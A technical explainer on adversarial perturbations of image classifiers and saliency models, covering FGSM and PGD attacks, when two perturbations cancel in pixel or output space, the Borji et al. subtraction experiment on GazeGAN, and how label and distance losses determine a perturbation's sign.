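# Whether Adversarial Perturbations Cancel, and What This Shows About Loss Functions

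## Adversarial perturbations and how to tell whether two of them cancel

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an input that causes a neural network to make a mistake. The input is usually a photograph, and the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet recognised correctly and changed them by about 0.0065 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. AlexNet then labelled every example printed in the paper as an ostrich. The definition has hardly changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with a panda that the network recognises and a near-identical panda that it misclassifies.

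Two perturbations of the same picture are arrays of numbers, so one can add them or subtract one from the other. The attack may then strengthen, weaken or disappear. The result depends on the loss function behind each perturbation and on the layer where the attack computes that loss. Whether the perturbations count as cancelling also depends on what "cancel" means, because two pictures can differ in almost every pixel and still get the same output.

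### How an attack finds its perturbation

An image classification network is a function $f$ that takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 numbers. A loss function reduces the network's output to a single number. Cross-entropy, the most common one, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to a given label. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, which requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value increased.

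The perturbation also needs a size limit, since painting over the whole picture would fool any classifier. The L2 size of a perturbation is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) lists these two as the common choices. They differ sharply in high dimensions. An L-infinity limit of $\varepsilon$ lets every pixel value change by $\varepsilon$ at once, so in the photograph above the L2 size can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\varepsilon$.

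Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest attack on this fact. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step,

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),$$

which moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. To see why such a crude step works, take a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. The change $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The L-infinity size stays at $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, while the effect grows in proportion to $n$. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

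Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and, after each step, moves the picture back inside the allowed region $S$ around the original:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right).$$

PGD usually starts from a random point in the region of allowed perturbations. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. It has become a standard benchmark.

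Both formulas, as written, describe untargeted attacks, which increase the loss on the correct label and accept any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance and decreases the loss on it, so the step has a minus sign. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, note that untargeted attacks are usually easier, because they only need to lower confidence in one answer, not raise confidence in a particular other one. When the output is a map instead of a label, the attacker can choose a guide image and push the output towards that image's map.

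All of these are output-space attacks, which compute their loss on the network's final output. Borji, Che and colleagues (2019) call them "image-space" attacks in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*. A feature-space attack computes its loss on a hidden layer, for instance as the distance between the picture's activations there and those of a guide image. It then follows the gradient of that loss back to the pixels, as in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016), so the perturbation is still a change to the picture.

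A perturbation made to fool one network sometimes fools another, which researchers call transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) tested perturbations made for one network on four others with the same architecture and training procedure but different random seeds. When the perturbations were small, a sizable share of those that fooled the first network hardly transferred to the others.

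### Cancelling in the pixels and cancelling in the output

To say what two perturbations do together one needs the Jacobian $J$ of the network at the picture $x$. This is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which score $i$ changes with pixel value $j$. A small perturbation $a$ shifts the scores by about $Ja$. A second one, $b$, contributes its own shift:

$$f(x + a + b) \approx f(x) + Ja + Jb.$$

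For subtraction, the last sign flips. The same rule describes a hidden layer if the rows of $J$ represent features instead of scores. The rule is an approximation, and it is less accurate along adversarial directions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along random ones.

The Jacobian also connects a perturbation to its loss. By the chain rule, an output-space attack follows the gradient $J^{\top} g$, where $g$ measures how the loss changes with each score. Changing the loss changes $g$ but not $J$.

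Two perturbations $a$ and $b$ can cancel in the pixels or in the output. They cancel in the pixels if $a + b = 0$, which restores the original picture. They cancel in the output if $J(a+b) = 0$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the pixels. The scores are then unchanged to first order, even if the picture has changed. Pixel cancellation implies output cancellation, but the converse is false. With 150,528 pixel values and 1,000 classes, $J$ has only 1,000 rows, so the picture can change along at least 149,528 independent directions without changing any score, to first order.

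The problem appears even with two pixels. If the score is $s = 3x_1 + x_2$, then $J = (3, 1)$, and the perturbation $a = (0.1, 0)$ raises $s$ by 0.3.

| Second change | Inner product with $a$ | Its own effect on $s$ | Effect of $a$ plus the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = (0, -0.3)$ | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| $c = (-0.1, 0.3)$ | −0.01 | 0 | +0.3 |
| $-a = (-0.1, 0)$ | −0.01 | −0.3 | 0 |

The change $b$ is at right angles to $a$, so nobody who compared the two as patterns would call them opposites, yet they cancel exactly in the output. The change $c$ points partly against $a$ (the angle between them is about 108°), but it has no effect on the score, so the attack survives at full strength. This is true even though $c$ has the same inner product with $a$ as $-a$ does, and $-a$ cancels the attack completely.

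So to tell whether two perturbations cancel, we should measure the inner products of the second perturbation with the rows of $J$, not the angle between the two perturbations.

This also happens beyond tiny examples, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles. The cosine between them in $n$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.0026 for the photograph above. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around the same image and compared the resulting perturbations. The angles between them were close to 90°, much as for random points, but their losses stayed in a narrow band even over 100,000 restarts. Perturbations with almost nothing in common as pixel patterns therefore had nearly the same effect on the loss. Some even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. By the first-order rule these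 should have lowered the loss, so the rule evidently no longer held at that scale.

The terminology in the literature is confusing here. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes the perturbations produced by different network architectures as "roughly orthogonal", meaning that a perturbation from network A barely changes the output of network B. This is a claim about B's Jacobian, although it sounds like one about the angles between pixel patterns.

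### Adding, subtracting and undoing

Experimenters have put pairs of perturbations together in three different ways, and it is easy to take evidence from one for evidence about another.

The most common test is to add two perturbations to a clean picture and see whether the result is a stronger attack. Xie and colleagues did this with perturbations from several networks because they wanted one picture that fools all of them. If each perturbation has almost no effect on the other's network, both attacks still work when added together. This result rules out strong cancellation, but there was little reason to expect any.

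One can instead subtract a ready-made attack $b$ from a picture that already carries another attack $a$, as Borji and colleagues did with models that predict where people look in an image. To first order, the remaining effect is $Ja - Jb$. Two perturbations that push the scores the same way therefore reinforce each other when added and cancel when subtracted, while two that push in opposite directions do the reverse. To interpret a claim that two perturbations "cancel", one must know whether they were added or subtracted.

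In the remaining design, a defender has only the attacked picture $x + a$ and computes a new change, a counter-perturbation, to undo the damage. Morimoto and colleagues compute gradients that lower the network's confidence in its current label and keep stepping until the label changes, in the hope of returning the picture to its original class. The search starts at $x + a$ and uses the Jacobian there, so the counter-perturbation depends on $a$. A change that works certainly exists, because $-a$ is one, but it is an open question whether a defender who does not know $a$ can find one. Success would show that the attack left a usable trace in the network's response, but not that two attacks made independently tend to oppose each other.

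### What a fair test controls for

If subtracting $b$ from an attacked picture restores the right label, that doesn't show that $b$ cancelled the attack, because subtracting any other perturbation might have restored the label too.

Random noise of the same size should, in theory, be harmless. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected inner product of zero with any fixed vector, so on average it does not change a linear score. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that if the boundary between two classes does not curve too much, a change in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial change to flip the label, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For the photograph above, that is a factor of several hundred.

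But this factor multiplies the distance to the nearest boundary, and an attacked picture often sits right next to one. In the two-pixel example, if the label flips once $s$ has risen by 0.25, the attack $a$, which raises it by 0.3, overshoots by 0.05. A second change that removes that 0.05, a sixth of the attack's effect, restores the label. Morimoto and colleagues rely on this fragility. Attacks optimised to be as small as possible land close to the boundary, where a small further change is likely to alter the label again. A recovered label is therefore weak evidence of cancellation unless noise of equal size recovers it less often, and reporting how far the scores moved back is better than counting labels.

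Even a perturbation that is mostly random and only slightly informed can do much better than pure noise. Fawzi and colleagues found that the factor drops to $\sqrt{d/m}$ for the best perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace, so searching 1% of the dimensions is enough to bring it down to 10.

An early experiment shows how much a comparison with noise can change the interpretation of a transfer result. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a network with two layers of 100 units then misclassified 20.3% of the perturbed images. Gaussian noise more than four times as large produced 5% errors, so the perturbations did transfer. Perturbations from the 100-unit network gave a similar error rate, 21.1%, on a heavily regularised linear classifier. This is no evidence of transfer, because that classifier got 21.2% of its training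 images wrong with no perturbation, and noise gave error rates of 18.3% or 22.7%, depending on its strength.

Noise and a perturbation of equal L2 size can differ in how that size is spread over the pixels, as well as in direction. Shuffling the perturbation avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues randomly permuted the rows and columns of their perturbations, which scrambles the arrangement but keeps every value, and so both the L2 and the L-infinity size. One of their segmentation networks scored 48.04% on clean images, 3.98% under attack, and 48.04% again when the perturbation was shuffled. Across the eight networks in that comparison, shuffled perturbations never lowered the score by more than half a percentage point. A subtraction experiment could use the same control by subtracting a shuffled $b$. If that weakens the attack as much as subtracting $b$ itself, the weakening doesn't depend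 on how $b$ is arranged.

Adding perturbations can also increase their total size. Two perturbations of equal length at right angles add up to one that is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, and two sign-method perturbations can together change a single pixel value by $2\varepsilon$. When Xie and colleagues summed perturbations from four networks, the average size of the sum was $4.0 \times 10^{-3}$, while none of the four averaged more than $2.9 \times 10^{-3}$ on its own test set. A sum that does more damage than its parts may just be a bigger attack, so the fair comparison is with a single perturbation scaled up to the same size. Controlling for size can reverse conclusions. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) compared the loss functions behind three popular attacks while holding the total perturbation constant. The iterative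 sign method, which has a reputation for speed, needed the most iterations.

A common measure of undoing is the destruction rate, which *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) adopts from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It is the share of images that the network gets right again after some transformation, among those it got right when clean and wrong under attack. The rate doesn't measure how the transformation affects clean images, so they need a separate check. In the 2016 experiments, printing the images and photographing the prints undid 40.4% of the attacks by one iterative method on randomly chosen images, counting only the network's first guess. This transformation makes no use of the loss function, so a second perturbation computed to cancel the first should be compared with a similarly simple transformation.

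The destruction rate does not measure how the same treatment affects a picture that nobody has attacked. To first order, if $Jb = Ja$, subtracting $b$ from the attacked picture restores the original scores, while subtracting $b$ from the clean picture moves its scores by $-Ja$, as far as the attack would have moved them but in the opposite direction. Whether this shift does any harm depends on the loss function, but in practice it can. Morimoto and colleagues report that an earlier defence, which adds a reverse perturbation to its inputs, notably lowers accuracy on clean images, and they designed their own method to run only on inputs that a separate detector has flagged.

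## The subtraction experiment on models of visual attention

The closest thing to a direct test of subtraction is an April 2019 preprint by Borji and colleagues. They attacked a saliency model, a network that outputs a map of where people are likely to look in a picture. They made the attack with one loss function, subtracted a perturbation made with another, and checked how much of the attack was left. A map can recover partially, so the test avoids the problem with counting recovered labels.

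### What a saliency model predicts

The right answer for a saliency model comes from eye tracking. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, describe how this was done for MIT300, a benchmark of 300 photographs. Thirty-nine people looked at each photograph for two seconds, and each person's eyes typically came to rest on four to six points, called fixations. Researchers either keep the fixations as separate points or blur them into a continuous fixation map. The model tries to predict that map from the photograph alone.

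Borji and colleagues attacked a version of GazeGAN, a saliency model from the same group. *How is Gaze Influenced by Image Transformations?* (Che, Borji and colleagues, 2019) describes GazeGAN as a modified U-Net. A U-Net compresses an image into a small grid of features, then expands the grid into a map, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. A second network was trained to distinguish GazeGAN's maps from human ones, while GazeGAN was trained to produce maps that the second network would mistake for human ones. The group designed GazeGAN to cope with noise, compression and rotation, which, unlike adversarial perturbations, are not computed to cause errors.

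### Four ways to compare two maps

Attacking such a model requires a numerical measure of how well two maps match. Borji and colleagues used four such measures and a mixture of them. In the formulas below, $P$ is the model's map, $Q$ is the reference map and $i$ runs over the pixels. The first three formulas follow the definitions in Bylinskii and colleagues.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats both maps as probability distributions that sum to 1:

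$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_i Q_i\log\left(\epsilon+\frac{Q_i}{\epsilon+P_i}\right).$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. KL is close to 0 for identical maps and becomes very large if the model predicts almost no attention at a place where people looked.

The linear correlation coefficient (CC) divides the covariance of the two maps by the product of their standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{CC}(P,Q)=\frac{\sigma(P,Q)}{\sigma(P)\,\sigma(Q)}.$$

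The correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect linear match, 0 for no linear relation, and −1 for a map that is bright exactly where the reference is dark.

Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the fixation points and not the blurred map. It shifts and rescales $P$ to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages the result over the $N$ pixels where people fixated:

$$\mathrm{NSS}(P,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{P_i-\mu(P)}{\sigma(P)}\,B_i,$$

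where $B_i$ is 1 at a fixated pixel and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who uses NSS therefore needs a set of points to aim at, and a map alone is not enough.

The L1 loss is the plain sum of absolute differences, $\sum_i |P_i-Q_i|$.

A mixture is a weighted sum of these. Che and colleagues train GazeGAN on a mixture that weights KL by 10, L1 by 1, and CC and NSS by −2 each, and also includes a term that compares the histograms of the two maps. The weights on CC and NSS are negative because both rise as the maps get closer, whereas a loss has to fall.

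A four-pixel map is enough to show that the measures give conflicting results. Suppose the reference is $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, with a single fixation on the first pixel.

| Model's map | KL | CC | NSS | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.18 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.17 | −0.33 | −0.58 | 1.2 |

The second map is a washed-out copy of the reference. It gets a perfect score on CC and NSS, because adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number changes neither metric. It still differs from the reference under KL and L1. An attack meant to turn the model's output into the reference would stop at the washed-out map if it used CC or NSS, whose gradients are zero there, but would continue if it used KL or L1. So attacks with the same goal can change the output, and hence the pixels, in different ways.

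### The two attacks and their strength

Let $F(x)$ be the model's map for picture $x$. The targeted attack picks a guide image with map $R_G$ and pulls the output towards it:

$$x^{t+1}=x^t-\alpha\,\mathrm{scale}\left(\nabla_x L(F(x^t),R_G)\right).$$

The untargeted attack pushes the output away from $R_x$, the map that belongs to the original picture:

$$x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{scale}\left(\nabla_x L(F(x^t),R_x)\right).$$

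For both rules, Borji and colleagues print a min-max scaling of the gradient $g$,

$$\mathrm{scale}(g)=\frac{g-\min g}{\max g-\min g},$$

which maps the smallest entry to 0 and the largest to 1. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.002 and the maximum perturbation is 0.07. If that maximum applies to single pixel values, a pixel needs at least $0.07/0.002=35$ steps to reach it, and only the pixel with the largest gradient entry at every step would get there so soon. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.07 is about 18 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

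The feature-space version keeps the rules but computes the loss on a hidden layer. The layer consists of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned filter responds at each place in the picture. Borji and colleagues used 32 of the layer's 1,024 feature maps, about 3%. They count this as an advantage, since the attacker needs only part of the model's information. But the loss does not measure the other 992 maps, so those can change in any way during the attack. Two perturbations that have the same effect on the chosen 32 may affect the rest quite differently.

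On clean pictures, the version the preprint calls GazeGAN-1 had a CC of 0.796. The targeted attack lowered this to 0.388 and the untargeted attack to −0.424.

Even a perfect targeted attack would leave CC above 0, because it would produce the map of another picture, and people tend to look near the middle of any photograph. On MIT300, Bylinskii and colleagues found that the fixation map of a randomly chosen other image had an average CC of 0.20 with the correct map, and a plain blob in the centre had 0.38. These baselines vary between sets of pictures, but they suggest that a CC of 0.388 is about what one would get by always guessing the centre.

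The untargeted attack lowered CC by 1.220, about three times the 0.408 drop from the targeted attack. The resulting CC of −0.424 is far worse than an unrelated map would get, and it means that the model now tends to predict attention where people do not look.

### Subtracting one perturbation from another

Suppose $a$ is a perturbation made with one loss in one space, for instance KL on the output, and $b$ is one made with another loss, in the same space or the other. Borji and colleagues fed the model $x+a-b$ and measured the CC. If $b$ is $a$ itself, the subtraction returns the clean picture and CC goes back to its clean value, which gives the test a natural upper end. The share of the damage that the subtraction undoes is

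$$\frac{\mathrm{CC}(x+a-b)-\mathrm{CC}(x+a)}{\mathrm{CC}(x)-\mathrm{CC}(x+a)}.$$

By this measure, given the averages above, a gain of 0.2 in CC would undo about half of the targeted attack but only a sixth of the untargeted one. Borji and colleagues show the individual results in a figure, but their text describes only the pattern, in phrases such as "to some extent", and doesn't say how large the effect is.

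For targeted attacks, perturbations made with KL and CC on the model's output weakened each other. No other pair did so noticeably, whether the second perturbation came from a different loss on the output or from a hidden layer.

Untargeted attacks cancelled more, but asymmetrically. Subtracting an output-space KL or CC perturbation weakened most of the other attacks to some extent. Subtracting a feature-space perturbation also weakened the other feature-space attacks, but it barely affected the output-space ones.

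In the preprint's opening summary, Borji and colleagues claim that targeted perturbations from different losses do not cancel at all, but their own KL and CC pair is a counterexample. Their results show only that most targeted pairs did not cancel in one model.

They attribute this to output-space perturbations being dense and feature-space ones being sparse. A dense pattern covers most of the pixels that a sparse one changes, but subtracting the sparse pattern leaves most of the dense one in place. This fits the lopsided result for untargeted attacks, though the argument is only about the pixels, not the output.

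The negative result for targeted attacks is, if anything, more surprising. If every attack on a picture uses the same guide image, all the successful ones move the output towards the same map. The shifts $Ja$ and $Jb$ should then be similar, and to first order the remaining effect $Ja-Jb$ should be small for every pair, not just for KL and CC. The first-order rule may have broken down at this perturbation size, or the attacks may have reached the guide's map only in part and in different respects. A weak $b$ could also explain the result, since a perturbation that shifts the output half as far as $a$ can remove at most half of the shift. Borji and colleagues' text does not separate these possibilities, which would require comparing the output maps for $x+a$, $x+b$ and $x+a-b$.

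### The missing controls

Borji and colleagues report no control in which they subtract noise of the same size, so the weakening may not come from $b$ in particular.

Random noise barely affects a saliency model on clean pictures. *A New Ensemble Adversarial Attack Powered by Long-term Gradient Memories* (Che, Borji and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the same group on attacks that transfer between models, reports this for a model called SALICON. Noise with an average change of 0.078 per pixel lowered the model's CC by only 0.0003, from 0.7748. The group's own attack, at the same average size, lowered it by 0.4180. So if a subtraction makes the result worse, the size of $b$ alone is probably not the cause.

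Noise may matter more on an attacked picture, because an attack may depend on a delicate arrangement of pixel values that noise can disturb. *ROSA* (2019) uses this idea to defend models that pick out the most prominent object in a scene. It adds generic noise to the input to destroy the adversarial pattern, then uses a network trained to predict well from the noisy picture. The reported improvement comes from both parts together, so we can't tell from it what the noise would achieve alone. But if generic noise can break up an attack on a closely related task, some of the modest weakening among untargeted attacks might be unspecific damage of this kind. The selective results are harder to explain this way. Feature-space perturbations do not weaken output-space attacks, while KL and CC perturbations do, and generic noise would not produce that difference unless the perturbations differed a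 lot in size.

A second missing control is the effect of $-b$ on the clean picture, which matters most for the untargeted attacks. When an attack only maximises the distance from the model's own clean map, its sign can be arbitrary, so $-b$ may be about as harmful as $b$. Subtracting $b$ could then remove the effect of $a$ but still leave CC low because of the harm from $-b$, which would look like a failure to cancel.

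Using CC as the only metric also affects the results. Suppose a perfect targeted attack makes the model output another picture's map, and a subtraction turns this map into random values. With the MIT300 averages from Bylinskii and colleagues, CC would fall from 0.20 to 0.00, so the subtraction would seem to have strengthened the attack. KL would fall from 6.12 to 2.09, and since a lower KL is better, the subtraction would seem to have undone much of the damage. The results differ because KL gives a worse score to a confident wrong map than to a random one, while CC does the reverse. Whether a subtraction seems to weaken an attack can therefore depend on the metric, so a replication should report at least one metric of each kind.

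*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) shows how strongly the metric influences saliency maps. It converts several saliency models into probabilistic ones and derives the best map for each metric. Maps from different models for the same metric looked more alike than maps from the same model for different metrics. When attacks are scored by CC, one built on CC therefore has an advantage over one built on L1 or NSS, even before any subtraction. This may make the CC attack look stronger, and subtracting a stronger attack can also remove more.

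These results all come from one network, GazeGAN, which was trained on nearly the same losses that the attackers later used, with KL weighted most heavily. It is unknown whether KL and CC would also stand out in a saliency model trained on different losses.

### A brightness offset in the printed formula

The min-max scaling also has a problem, if the experiment used it as printed. This is an inference from the formula; Borji and colleagues do not report it.

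An ordinary gradient has positive and negative entries, so an attack should brighten some pixels and darken others. Min-max scaling removes the signs, so a gradient of $(-2, 0, 2)$ becomes $(0, 0.5, 1)$. The pixel with a gradient of zero, which has no influence on the loss, moves by half a step. The first pixel, which should move in the opposite direction to the third, doesn't move. Every entry of the scaled gradient is at least zero, so the targeted rule can only darken pixels and the untargeted rule can only brighten them.

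Each perturbation is then the sum of a roughly uniform shift in brightness and the adversarial pattern. The shift can easily be the larger of the two. Suppose the gradient is symmetric around zero and its largest entries are ten times its standard deviation, which is plausible if the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels. After scaling, the average entry is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Over 35 steps in a constant direction, the uniform shift grows to 0.035 and the pattern to about 0.0035.

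Now take two such perturbations of the same attack type whose patterns have nothing in common. Their cosine is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.99,$$

so as arrays of numbers they look almost identical. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared brightness shift and leaves a difference of about 0.005 per pixel, a seventh of the original size. Any harm that the shift had done to the saliency map would vanish with it, and an experimenter would see cancellation between two attacks that had only their brightness in common.

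How much harm the shift does is unclear. A uniform change of 0.035 is about 9 brightness levels out of 255, which a trained network probably tolerates fairly well. If so, the offset inflates the similarity of the perturbations but hardly affects the CC scores.

The results are also evidence against the offset as the main cause. If all perturbations of one type shared a shift, there should be some weakening in every pair, but Borji and colleagues found very little among the targeted ones. This argument isn't conclusive, because the shift may differ between losses. If the largest positive entry of a gradient is three times the size of the largest negative one, a zero entry is scaled to 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the shift is half as large. KL and CC on the output might have similar shifts while the other losses do not. I doubt this, but the reported results don't rule it out.

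Borji and colleagues describe their feature-space perturbations as sparse, which seems inconsistent with the formula in the preprint. Under that formula, a pixel with no influence on the loss still changes at nearly every step, so hardly any pixel would keep its original value. They may have meant sparse relative to a uniform background, or their code may have scaled the gradient differently from the formula. If the code did differ, the offset may never have existed.

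In their later ensemble attack, Che and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values. This scaling keeps the signs, so a pixel with no influence on the loss does not change. Repeating the subtraction test with this scaling would settle the question. Subtracting a shuffled copy of $b$ would also help, because shuffling removes the pattern but keeps the brightness offset.

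The subtraction test appears to have no published replication and no public code. The ensemble paper does not repeat it, but was released with a collection of 13 common attacks, its own attack and 16 trained models, which would cover much of the work of a replication. Che, Borji and colleagues (2021) later published a related journal article, *Adversarial Attack Against Deep Saliency Models Powered by Non-Redundant Priors*, but all the numbers and patterns above come from the 2019 preprint.

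## Why some loss functions fix the sign of a perturbation and others do not

Subtracting a perturbation $b$ means adding $-b$, so the result depends partly on what $-b$ does on its own. Some attacks use a label loss, which compares the network's output with a class label. When $b$ comes from one of these attacks, $-b$ usually makes the network more confident in the right answer. Other attacks use a distance loss, which measures how far the output is from a reference, often the network's own output on the clean picture. With that reference, $-b$ can do as much damage as $b$, and the random noise at the start of the attack may determine whether it produces $b$ or $-b$.

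### Label losses slope at the clean picture

Let $z_k$ be the network's score for class $k$. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_m e^{z_m}$, so the cross-entropy for label $c$ is

$$L = -z_c + \log\sum_m e^{z_m}.$$

Ozbulak and colleagues differentiate this with respect to the pixels. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the label and 0 for every other class, the result is

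$$\nabla L = -\nabla z_c + \sum_m p_m\nabla z_m = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla z_k.$$

Each class contributes the gradient of its score to the loss gradient, weighted by its probability minus its label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the weights are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A small step up the loss gradient therefore raises the weighted average score of the two wrong classes relative to the score of the correct one.

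The margin loss leaves out the probabilities. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which studies ensembles of networks, attacks with

$$M = z_t - \max_{i\neq t} z_i,$$

where $t$ is the correct label. $M$ is negative exactly when the network misclassifies the picture, so the attack lowers it. If $j$ is the strongest wrong class, the gradient is $\nabla z_t - \nabla z_j$, the difference of two score gradients.

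Both gradients are non-zero on almost any clean picture. The margin gradient is zero only if the two score gradients are identical. But Ozbulak and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero as the network grows confident in the label that the loss uses. This happens at the end of a targeted attack, once the network has accepted the target, and at the start of an untargeted attack, because its label is the correct one. If every entry of the gradient falls below the computer's numerical precision, the computed gradient is zero, and taking its sign still gives zero. *Strength in Numbers* includes attacks on the margin loss as a check against this failure.

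For a small perturbation $d$, the slope fixes what a reversal does:

$$L(x \pm d) \approx L(x) \pm \nabla L\cdot d.$$

If a small perturbation $d$ raises the loss, $-d$ lowers it by about the same amount. With larger perturbations, $-d$ often still lowers the loss, but the two changes can differ greatly in size. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the right class 4 points above the other, which corresponds to a probability of 98.2% and a cross-entropy of 0.018. An attack that lowers this margin by 5 points raises the loss to 1.313. If the reversed attack raises the margin by 5 points, it does no harm, but it lowers the loss only to 0.0001 because the loss was already close to zero.

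This is a rule about small perturbations, and some of the PGD perturbations that Mądry and colleagues compared broke it.

### The "Butterfly Effect" study

If label losses slope at the clean picture, some small perturbations should improve a network's answers. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Butterfly Effect*, looked for such perturbations and claimed to be the first to do so. They trained a generator, a network that takes a picture and outputs a perturbation for it, to make a classifier give either the right label or a wrong one. A second network learned to judge whether the classifier would give the perturbed picture the desired label. The classifier itself stayed fixed.

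The table gives accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, for classifiers pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

| Classifier | Clean pictures | Perturbed to raise accuracy | Perturbed to lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.0% | 93.6% | 5.15% |
| ResNet-101 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 5.32% |
| VGG-16 | 83.4% | 94.6% | 1.00% |
| DenseNet-169 | 95.4% | 95.9% | 9.21% |

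Classifiers without the ImageNet training gained much more. ResNet-50 rose from 61% to 84.9%, and VGG-16 from 52% to 91.3%.

These gains are less surprising given that part of the generator had been trained on ImageNet. A well-trained network could recognise the object and alter the pixels to help a badly trained one recognise it. Yoo and colleagues similarly describe the perturbation as a summary of information from a large external dataset.

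The study also doesn't show that reversing a harmful perturbation makes it helpful. Yoo and colleagues trained a separate generator for each goal and penalised the size of the perturbation 30,000 times more heavily when lowering accuracy than when raising it. Their results show that both kinds of perturbation exist, and the gradient formulas imply that the two kinds are opposites for small changes.

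### Distance losses are flat at the clean picture

Now let the loss be the distance between the output on the perturbed picture and the output on the clean one. It is zero when the perturbation $d$ is zero, and it can't be negative, so the clean picture is a minimum. If the loss is smooth, its gradient there is zero. The first term that matters is the quadratic one,

$$D(d) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}Hd,$$

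where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the clean picture. Replacing $d$ with $-d$ changes nothing, because the two minus signs multiply to a plus.

The model's output depends on the sign of the perturbation. To first order, $d$ shifts the scores by $Jd$ and $-d$ shifts them by $-Jd$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. But if the loss is half the squared length of that shift, its Hessian is $H = J^{\top}J$, and the loss is the same for $d$ and $-d$.

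For the KL divergence between two sets of class probabilities, $H$ is the Fisher information matrix,

$$F = \sum_k p_k\,(\nabla\log p_k)(\nabla\log p_k)^{\top},$$

as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*. The approximation has an error of third order. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) writes out the same expansion for a change to a model's parameters, with a remainder proportional to the cube of the size of the change. Applied to pixels, this means that $d$ and $-d$ can differ in their effect on KL only from the third order on.

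That difference is negligible for tiny perturbations but can become large. In the two-class example with a margin of 4, lowering the margin by 0.1 gives a KL only about 7% higher than raising it by 0.1. For shifts of 5, KL is 1.21 in the downward direction and 0.07 in the upward one. A KL attack on an already confident classifier can therefore fail completely if it starts in the upward direction, because KL keeps rising as the margin grows, and the attack keeps making the network more confident in the right answer.

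### Virtual adversarial training

In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues find a small perturbation that changes the network's output probabilities as much as possible, then train the network to change less in that direction. They wanted to use unlabeled images, so they measure the change from the network's current output. They point out that the gradient of this distance is always zero when the perturbation is zero, so it gives no initial direction to follow.

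They turn to the Hessian instead. Among all perturbations of a given L2 size, the quadratic form is largest along the dominant eigenvector $u$, the direction that $H$ stretches most. Computing $H$ in full would be too expensive, so they use power iteration. This method starts from a random unit vector $d$ and repeatedly replaces it with $Hd$, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication amplifies the part of $d$ along $u$ more than the rest. The product $Hd$ needs only one gradient, taken a tiny distance $\xi$ away from the clean picture:

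$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

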